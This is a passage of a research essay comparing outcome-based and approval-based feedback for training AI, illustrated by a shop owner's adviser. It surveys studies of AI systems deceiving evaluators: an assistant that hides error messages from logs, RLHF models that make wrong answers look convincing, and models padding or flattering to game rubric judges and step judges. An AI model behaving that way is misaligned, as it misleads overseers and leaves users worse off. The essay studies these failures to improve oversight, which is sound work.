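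Replacing the human evaluator with a strong model would not remove the need to see results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. A forecast that repeated the last score had an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation accounted for at least 0.21. The models' error was about halfway between the two.

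## What does it take to judge a long-run outcome?

Judging results avoids relying on forecasts of what will work, which are often poor, but the shop owner would have to wait a year for feedback. The figures she then gets would be partly due to luck, and she couldn't tell from them which of the year's decisions made the difference. They might also leave out something she would care about if she could see it. Having more customers would make the figures depend less on luck, but it wouldn't show her what they leave out.

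### 170 customers and a year

Two groups of customers on the same plan would also end the year with slightly different percentages, so the owner has to decide how big a gap to take seriously. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of customers needed for each plan is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

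Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of customers who stay, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. For 40% and 55%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 customers per plan. If faster delivery raised the share only to 42%, the owner would need about 9,500 per plan, because a gap 7.5 times smaller requires a trial about 56 times larger. A shop might well have the 340 customers needed for both plans in the first case, but few shops have the 19,000 needed in the second.

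She could accept less certainty and adopt whichever plan kept more customers. If the true shares were 40% and 55%, delivery would come out ahead in about 92% of trials with 50 customers per plan. If they were 40% and 42%, the better plan would come out ahead less than two-thirds of the time, even with 170 customers per plan. Reinforcement learning also accepts less certainty. It makes many small adjustments, some in the wrong direction, and relies on chance errors averaging out.

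Having more customers does not shorten the wait. If the adviser improves in rounds, proposing new plans based on the last results, ten rounds take ten years. By then the shop's competitors and customers will have changed, and what the adviser learned in the first round may no longer be true. The owner can test several plans at the same time, but each needs its own 170 customers.

### Which month's advice made the difference?

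Now suppose the trial compares two advisers that each make one recommendation a month. One keeps 55% of its customers and the other keeps 40%. The result shows which adviser did better, but not which of its twelve recommendations helped.

If each month's advice contributed equally to the 15-point gap, each month accounted for 1.25 points. Detecting an effect that small takes about 25,000 customers for each version of that month's advice. The owner could use the same 50,000 customers for all twelve months by randomly choosing each customer's version every month, but this works well only if the effect of one month's advice doesn't depend on the advice given in other months. A discount in March might help only customers who had an apology in February, and twelve choices between two versions can combine in 4,096 ways.

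Leike and colleagues considered it an advantage of outcome feedback that the user can leave credit assignment to the AI. But the AI still has the same problem. It can reduce the problem by learning the value of intermediate states, so that advice given in March gets credit if it leaves the shop in a state where customers usually stay. However, it has to learn those values from the few completed years or take them from the owner, whose estimates depend on her theory of what works.

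### Judging a decision by its luck

In December the owner might reread one piece of January's advice alongside the figures and rate it again. Psychologists have found that people who do this tend to show outcome bias, rating a decision more highly if it turned out well, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. Baron and Hershey asked the students to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man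 died.

Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 people who said the outcome should not count, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports the same pattern in another 409 people, with ratings of 4.79 after good outcomes and 3.04 after bad ones.

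Professional evaluators do this too. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees in the Netherlands to score six cases from 1 to 10. In every case the trainee overlooked a possible diagnosis, for example by treating a patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. The average score was 6.26 when the patient happened to recover and 5.25 when the patient got worse. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed depending on the outcome. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the process, so a developer who read only the comments would have taken them for judgements of the trainee's reasoning.

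People comparing routes in the delivery van experiments tended to judge decisions more than results, while people judging decisions here let the results influence them. Evaluators apparently mix the two, whether the developer asks them to judge decisions or results.

Baron and Hershey point out that results can be fair evidence about a decision. If the decision-maker knew things the judge did not, a good result suggests that this knowledge was sound. This matters when an AI knows more than its evaluator. People can also learn the odds from results, but only over a series of similar decisions. Even ten operations with a death rate of 8% have a 43% chance of producing no deaths, so an evaluator who relied on them could easily conclude that the operation was safe.

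Luck does less harm if the developer has evaluators judge results separately from decisions. Good and bad luck average out when evaluators score the results of enough cases, and they can rate decisions before they learn the results.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Averaging does not help if the evaluator sees a misleading part of the result every time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem using the example of an AI assistant that installs software. The evaluator reads only a log, and the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of it.

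A example with made-up numbers shows how training goes wrong. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4 to the user, and not trying is worth 0. A failure with an error message is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Successes appear in the log whether or not the assistant hides errors. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried. She therefore values such a log at 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.8.

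| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.8 |
| Tries, with errors shown | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0 | 1.6 |

Training on her feedback produces an assistant that hides errors. With these numbers, this happens whenever she puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%. Once the assistant always hides errors, every empty log means a failed installation. If she knew that, she would value an empty log at −4 and rate showing errors higher. She is mistaken about how the assistant behaves, and training changes that behavior while she is giving feedback.

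Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They call the opposite fault overjustification, which occurs when an evaluator is too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the evaluator takes the lack of one to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. The researchers compare the assistant to a student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

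They proved that when the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best must either inflate its results or overjustify them, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse to her. The proof assumes that the evaluator is otherwise consistent, so real evaluators could do worse.

Aiming for a good result is therefore different from aiming for one that looks good, even when the evaluator judges only results. An adviser that closed customers' complaints without resolving them would give the shop owner a similarly clean record.

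### Did training teach models to mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this gap with real evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to resemble human judgements. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After training, the share they approved rose much more than the share that was correct, which barely changed.

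| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These numbers need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training program had cut the stories to about a tenth of their usual length. In roughly 87% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they ran this set-up themselves, the trained model answered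 with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both it and the reward model the full stories, and had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because evaluators in real life often lack the time to read everything. Many evaluators do lack that time, but a developer would not normally hide the story from the model that has to answer questions about it.

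Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task, where the program had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. It fits the narrower conclusion that training makes answers look better when the AI cannot find the right answer and the scorer cannot recognise it. When both the AI and the scorer had the story, becoming more accurate was a good way to earn reward.

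The models in these experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far behind current ones. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) found the same gap with an AI judge, which gave its highest ranking to the advisory system whose decisions had the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions but wrote fluently, and AI judges tend to favour long, confident answers. The test covered one family of judges and one task, and the researchers themselves defined what counted as a good outcome.

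### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues trained the more honest shopping chatbot with their method, hindsight simulation, which addresses both the delay and the evaluator's limited view. The evaluator compares two simulated conversations only after seeing how each purchase turned out.

The method changes whose beliefs the feedback depends on. If U is how well things turn out for the shopper, the two kinds of rating estimate

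immediate rating: the average of U, given what the shopper believes after the chat

hindsight rating: the average of U, given what the simulator believes without seeing the chat

The shopper's goals are the same in both. An exaggerated description can raise the immediate rating directly, but it can affect the hindsight rating only by changing what she buys, and that rating reflects the consequences.

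Liang and colleagues tried this in three settings (shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice), with 10,000 training comparisons in each. They also measured how well shoppers actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable items divided by the price paid, so paying $625 when the cheapest suitable television cost $500 scored 0.8.

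In the trial with 200 people, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Customers of the chatbot trained on hindsight averaged 0.43. The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up claims, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

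Hindsight is most useful when the outcome reveals information that the AI had and the evaluator lacked. The chatbot had information on whether the television had 8K resolution, so a buyer's disappointment was good evidence that it had misled her or left something out. Luck played little part in that outcome, so outcome bias is less of a concern than in the heart operation, where the doctor could not have known which patients would die.

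A year in the shop involves more steps than a purchase and depends more on chance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes will need simulations that adapt as events unfold. Feedback based on later observations can also bring back reward hacking unless the simulator is independent of the AI's actions.

### Working out what the evaluator thought she saw

Another remedy is to try to interpret the evaluator's feedback correctly without changing what she sees. In the software example, a program given her beliefs would treat her score of −0.8 for an empty log as 20% of the value of a hidden failure plus 80% of the value of not trying. If it were also given that not trying was worth 0, it could calculate that a hidden failure was worth −4, and it would train the assistant to show errors.

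Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four simulated cases where ordinary training failed to find the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of the three to luck. But a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant hid errors, so the feedback reveals only an average of what the two kinds of success are worth to the user. A program could infer that the user highly values success with hidden errors, and the feedback would not contradict that inference.

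The method also needs a list of everything the evaluator thinks might have happened, with probabilities, and nobody thinks about a long log this way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes describing the evaluator's beliefs by a few features she cares about. The paper begins with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program with a model of this mistaken belief could count their approval toward grasping instead of hovering.

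In their model, an outcome's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator's score applies the same weights to the features she believes were present. Suppose the shop owner cares about customers kept and customers misled. She gives 10 points to a month in which she believes the adviser kept ten customers and misled none, and 4 points to a month in which she believes it kept ten and misled two. Given these beliefs, a program can calculate that each customer kept is worth 1 and each customer misled is worth −3. She then gives 10 points to a third month, in which she believes the adviser kept ten customers and misled none, but it actually kept ten and misled five. The program can correct her score to 10 − 15 = −5.

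The calculation fails if she never suspects the adviser of misleading anyone, because her scores then contain no information about how much she would mind. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across everything she sees. They also showed that the developer's model of her beliefs need not be exact, as long as it can represent every set of values and scores that her true beliefs allow. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model but report no experiments. The program would also have to find out that the adviser misled five customers, which the owner missed.

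### Early signs in place of final results

Most organisations deal with slow results by measuring something sooner. The shop owner could count how many customers buy again within a month. Suppose 70% of the customers who did so last year were still buying at the end of the year, compared with 20% of the others. A repeat purchase within a month then looks like an excellent early sign.

She now tries the two plans and finds that 60% of customers who got discounts buy again within a month, compared with 50% of those who got faster delivery. She can use last year's figures to forecast how many will stay.

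| Plan | Bought again within a month | Forecast share who stay | Actual share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 60% | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50% | 40% |
| Faster delivery | 50% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% | 55% |

With about 385 customers per plan, she could detect the difference in second purchases after a month, but that difference would lead her to choose the worse plan. The forecast assumes that a second purchase implies the same final result under every plan. But discounts may bring back bargain hunters who then leave, while the benefit of fast delivery may show only after several orders. An early measure is safe to use when plans affect the final result only by changing that measure, and it misleads when a plan can change one without the other.

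Training makes this more likely, because it reinforces whatever raises the measure. As Liang and colleagues trained their chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while shoppers' real results fell below zero. In the trial with people, immediate ratings were significantly correlated with real results for the chatbot trained on hindsight (p = 0.0005) but not for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). Each chatbot had only about 100 users, so the second may still have had some correlation. A developer who had checked the ratings against results before training could have found them reliable, then made them unreliable by using them as the reward.

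Past trials of similar plans are a better check than past customers because they show whether plans that raised the early measure also raised the final one. The owner can also train her adviser on monthly purchases while following some customers under each plan for the full year. She will then find out if the two measures begin to diverge, though a year late.

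## What have language-model experiments shown about rewarding steps and rewarding answers?

Mathematics problems avoid most of the difficulties that the shop owner faces. A program can check a final answer at once, luck plays little part, and people can read the model's written reasoning. The remaining difficulty is credit assignment, because a wrong answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers have therefore used mathematics to compare language models trained on feedback about answers with those trained on feedback about steps.

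### Grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two methods, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers, and counted final-answer errors (a wrong number) and trace errors (a wrong step in a solution that still ends with the right number). In one trace error, the solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

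One version of the model learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. Another wrote its own solutions, starting from five worked examples, and learned from those that ended with the right number. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to help choose an answer. They trained one reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right and another to predict whether the steps so far were right.

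People labelled 1,560 solutions for the second reward model. For each one, they saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the language model's solution. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or had to be undone to reach the right answer.

| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer errors | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
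| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of human-written text per question instead of hundreds. But it produced more bad reasoning. The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 solutions per model, and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% trace error rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

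The third and fourth rows compare the two kinds of label most directly, because only the reward model differs. In that comparison, step labels helped very little. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model trained on answers had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time but the answer labels only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Rewarding solutions by this model's scores instead of by the final answer alone cut trace errors from 12.4% to 5.5% in the version that had seen only the five example human solutions.

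### Competition problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with models based on GPT-4 and harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. People who knew the final answer but had no reference solution marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. The researchers collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

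Lightman and colleagues tested only how well each reward model picked a correct solution from many. They did not use these rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, and the one trained on answers did clearly worse. On recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, the reward model trained on steps scored 72.9%, the one trained on answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

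The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of feedback and replaced the human labellers with the large step-trained reward model. Feedback on steps gave better results at every amount of data they tried. This is partly because an answer checker accepts solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning. But feedback on steps still gave better results when the large reward model replaced the checker and judged whole solutions, which avoids most of that problem.

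Lightman and colleagues explain the conflict with the earlier study mainly by the amount of feedback. In their own data, a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, which is the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. When an answer is wrong, the first mistake could be in any step, so it is harder to locate in a twenty-step solution than in a three-step one. And when most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, learning that another attempt failed adds little information.

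### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a different practical conclusion when it trained a reasoning model at large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following the required format. A program compared mathematics answers with the answer key and ran code on test cases.

The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training scored each one relative to the others:

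A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If we ignore format and four of the 16 solutions are right, each right one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every step in a solution gets the same score, so training discourages good steps in wrong solutions. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek could use such crude feedback because answers were so easy to check. During training, the model generated more than 5 million solutions, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

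DeepSeek also tried rewarding steps, but reports that the attempt was unsuccessful for three reasons. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define. Whether a step is correct is also hard to judge, because models label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so it needs costly retraining. The researchers also suspected that imposing human ways of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones, much as requiring approval for each move would have kept AlphaGo from playing move 37.

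The third objection is more about learned reward models than about rewarding steps, and DeepSeek also avoided using such models to judge answers to reasoning problems. The paper gives no controlled comparison and says the failures do not show that step rewards cannot work. It also reports that reward models trained on steps are good at choosing among finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. A model has far less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes in that setting than over thousands of rounds of training.

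Rewarding only answers did not produce a usable product, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the final model, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though the language reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also used learned reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating the results took too long.

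### How much can totals reveal?

A program that sees only final results might still be able to work out which steps were good. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied a program that knows each trajectory's return but not its individual rewards. It looks for step rewards that add up to the returns it has seen. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rewards it finds satisfy

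|estimated return of π − true return of π| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

for any policy π. H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories in the data, N is the number of reward functions the program considers, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which π takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data.

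Suppose the shop's data come from choosing at random between two versions of the advice each month. A policy that always picks the first version uses it twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. But only one year in 4,096 in the data has the first version in all twelve months. Jia and colleagues proved that learning from totals need only depend on C. Researchers had generally thought that it depended on the 4,096, which doubles with every added month. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step feedback does better in practice, the cause is probably a weakness in the training methods, not a lack of information in the totals.

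The theorem assumes that the data were collected in advance and cover whatever the new policy might do. It also assumes that each total is the sum of the true step rewards and that the true reward function is among those the program considers. The comparison uses true rewards as the step feedback too, so the result doesn't cover an evaluator with a wrong theory of what works. The result also doesn't show that totals are as good as step rewards with the same amount of data. With C unchanged, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for this guarantee by eight.

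Coverage is the most serious limitation for language models. If a discount in March helps only customers who had an apology in February, the state has to record the earlier advice, and C can still rise to 4,096. Text has the same problem, because the state of a model writing one token at a time is everything it has written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two measures of coverage essentially the same. The theorem is therefore less reassuring for a model writing a long proof than for a robot.

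### Step scores computed from later success

Developers can also score steps using final answers, without anyone judging the steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model continue a partial solution eight times from the step being scored. They labelled the step good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. A step from which only 10% of continuations succeed would still be labelled good 57% of the time, so a step with a good label can lead to the right answer but may still be invalid.

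These labels were nevertheless useful. A 7-billion-parameter model called Mistral answered 28.6% of MATH problems correctly before reinforcement learning, 31.3% after training with a reward model for answers, and 33.0% after training with the step scores. On GSM8K, the figures were 77.9%, 81.8% and 84.1%.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step's score should be the change it makes to the chance of a right answer. Here is an invented solution that starts with a 30% chance of success:

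| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Score if the chance is the reward | Score if the change is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes down a useful equation | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Restates the question | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solves the equation | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The changes in the chance of a right answer always add up to the final result minus the starting chance, so the model can raise its total only by getting the answer right. If each step is rewarded with the chance itself, restating the question ten more times earns another 5 points. This is the same problem as the sales assistant's endless conversation, with value in place of reward. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that the advantage of each step under any fixed policy is a safe reward if the estimates are accurate, while rewarding the expected return after each step can lead to a substantially worse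 policy.

The results also depend on which model writes the continuations, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. If the prover is the same as the model in training, its scores add nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning on answers, which already calculates them. A very strong prover succeeds even after a useless step, and a very weak one fails even after a good step, so their scores don't separate good steps from bad ones. The best provers are between these extremes and can be weaker than the model they help to train. In tests with models of up to 27 billion parameters, training with these scores produced models that were more than 6% more accurate than those trained with a reward model for answers, and it needed five to six times fewer samples. Earlier automatic step scores had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2%.

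Each of these scores rates a single step, as approval does, but comes from counting what happened afterward. An evaluator who wrongly believed in discounts could not distort the scores, but using them would break MONA's rule against relying on observed consequences. The developer must also be able to replay the situation many times. A model can finish the same half-written solution eight times in a few minutes, but the shop owner can't rerun her year from March.

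### Agents with long tasks

Much recent research concerns agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, websites or other software. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, explains that a single reward at the end of a task gives sparser and noisier feedback on each step as the task gets longer. It describes no single best training method. In one large comparison, smaller models did better with rewards in stages and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards.

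An agent's steps are harder to judge than a line of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from how the task eventually turned out. Several methods from the second half of 2026 do so in different ways:

- *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks during the task as well as at the end. If an agent has to meet four conditions and an action raises the number met from one to two, that action gets credit for the progress.
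- *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's own attention, its internal weighting of earlier text, to estimate which steps mattered for the final response. The final result then determines whether training rewards or penalises those steps. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this improved results while using 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment.
- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, trust a step's score less when later events explain most of the variation in results. If the chosen action accounts for only a fifth of that variation, the step's score gets a weight of about a fifth. This improved on other methods in simulated household, shopping and science tasks.

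The shop owner could use the third idea. One month's advice accounts for very little of whether a customer stays for a year, so she should judge her adviser mostly by the year's total and give little weight to apparent differences between months.

Learned step rewards have done well in some direct tests. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), researchers trained data-analysis agents with and without a reward model for steps. The agent trained with step rewards scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, beating the agent trained only on outcomes on both. The outcome-only agent stopped improving after 200 training steps. By then, its outputs had become much less varied and it had largely stopped trying new approaches, which is a known danger when feedback is sparse.

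DeepSeek's worry about learned judges also applies to agents. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), on agents that operate a phone or computer screen, warns that such agents can exploit a step judge's biases to earn reward without getting closer to the goal. It proposes rewarding milestones that a program can check. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) keeps the outcome reward separate and scores intermediate work against explicit conditions and recorded evidence. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks whether each operation's inputs and outputs have the declared form, so it needs no learned judge. Such a check is hard to fool, but it covers only what someone has specified, so an email to a customer can pass a format check and still annoy her.

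### Written criteria and model judges

For many tasks, a program can check neither the answer nor the steps. A standard approach for these tasks is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model score responses against it. *TRCA* (2026) extends rubrics to an agent's individual actions to help with credit assignment.

A rubric is a written theory of what works, so a rubric score for a finished response is often approval feedback, even though it may look like outcome feedback. If a model gives medical advice, for example, the outcome that matters is what happens to the patient, but the judge sees only the advice and a list of what good advice is supposed to contain.

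*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random error

The judge's bias includes a preference for long responses, flattery and statements that the response is correct. Suppose a short response has a true quality of 7 and gains nothing from the bias, while a padded one has a true quality of 6 and gains 2 points. On average, the judge gives the short response 7 and the padded one 8. Collecting more scores averages out the random error but leaves the bias, so training teaches the model to pad.

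*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that models trained on medical and science rubrics learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. The training judge and a stronger judge both graded the models' responses to other questions. Ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the problem, presumably because a trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward less reliably. This would help less with a bias that affects every criterion.

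Another remedy is to look for weaknesses in the rubric before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a model that tries to exploit the rubric, then repairs the rubric to catch what it did. Updating a rubric during training can address only tricks the model has already learned. Both kinds of repair make the score harder to cheat, but neither tests whether patients who follow the advice recover.

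### How far does mathematics bear on other work?

An evaluator can approve a valid step in mathematics without predicting anything. If 3x = 12, then x = 4, whatever the writer does next. The advice "offer discounts" is good only if customers stay, so judging it requires a prediction. A formal proof is correct exactly when every step is valid, so judging all its steps is the same as judging the result. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes advantage of this by using step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs, to train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language.

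The labellers in Lightman and colleagues' study made one kind of forecast, which was whether a step made progress towards the solution. They marked a valid step as positive if it did and neutral if it didn't. But the reward model chose solutions best when the researchers counted neutral steps as good, ignoring the judgement about progress. Its success therefore seems to come from people's ability to recognise valid steps, and is little evidence that they can recognise promising ones, as a shop owner or a reviewer of research proposals must.

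Labellers in both early studies also had help that few evaluators get. In one study they saw a full correct solution, and in the other they saw the correct answer. The owner needs an adviser because she doesn't know what works, so she has to rate January's plan without that kind of help.

Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be unusual because bad reasoning there usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers also encourages good reasoning. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The researchers suggest training on outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and on feedback about the process otherwise. They give computer chip design as an example of where to use outcomes, because power consumption and chip area are easy to measure but approving each design decision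 would take detailed expert knowledge.

The experiments are better evidence about credit assignment, which is a problem in any long task. They show that accurate information about steps can make learning faster, whether it comes from people, a proof checker or repeated continuations. Outside mathematics, information that accurate is hard to get. An owner who rated each month's advice by her mistaken belief in discounts would give her adviser twelve times as much feedback as a single yearly rating, but all of it would be biased toward discounts.

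## Is approval of actions a different target, or outcome reward by another route?

If the shop owner rates discounts highly only because she expects them to keep customers, her approval is a forecast of an outcome, and training on it looks like an indirect way of training on outcomes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks approval gives an AI a different and safer target. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that it mostly does not. Much of the disagreement is about whether evaluators approve of actions for any reason other than the results they expect.

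### An adviser that predicts ratings

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano describes an AI, Arthur, that works for a person, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate. Hugh can give just a few real ratings, from which Arthur learns to predict the rest. The shop's adviser would predict the score from 0 to 1 that the owner would give each plan after a few hours' thought, and recommend the plan with the highest predicted score.

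Such an adviser compares only the ratings of January's options, so it has no reason to make the owner easier to please later. If the owner would rate flattery 0.1 below honest advice in January, the adviser gives honest advice, even if flattery would raise each of her 11 later monthly ratings by 0.2.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both it and Hugh, so whichever is less capable limits Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano still expects the method to be useful. Because most of the ratings are hypothetical, one person can oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can have far more time, computing power and assistance than the real one. He can also judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine. Billions of these decisions, each as good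 as Hugh could make it with careful thought, might produce much better chess than he plays himself.

Christiano also claims that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does sloppy work, and Hugh soon notices. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because Hugh would correct it. In *Act based agents*, Christiano adds that an AI needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

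This argument works better for careless evaluators than for confidently mistaken ones. An adviser that predicted the owner's ratings would recommend discounts every year, and its work wouldn't look sloppy to her. The harm would be limited, though, because the shop would do about as badly as if she had followed her own theory without an adviser.

### The diamond and the bridge

Christiano argues in *Abstract approval-direction* that judging an action takes much less knowledge than judging a whole future. His example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An evaluator who reflected for long enough could learn where the diamond was. But to guide the AI, she only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. If box A has a 70% chance on that evidence, she should approve of A. If she knew where the diamond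 was, the AI would not choose any better, because it would have to predict her rating from the same evidence and would still pick A.

Judging the future is harder if the AI's actions have consequences for billions of years, because an evaluator would have to assess worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers.

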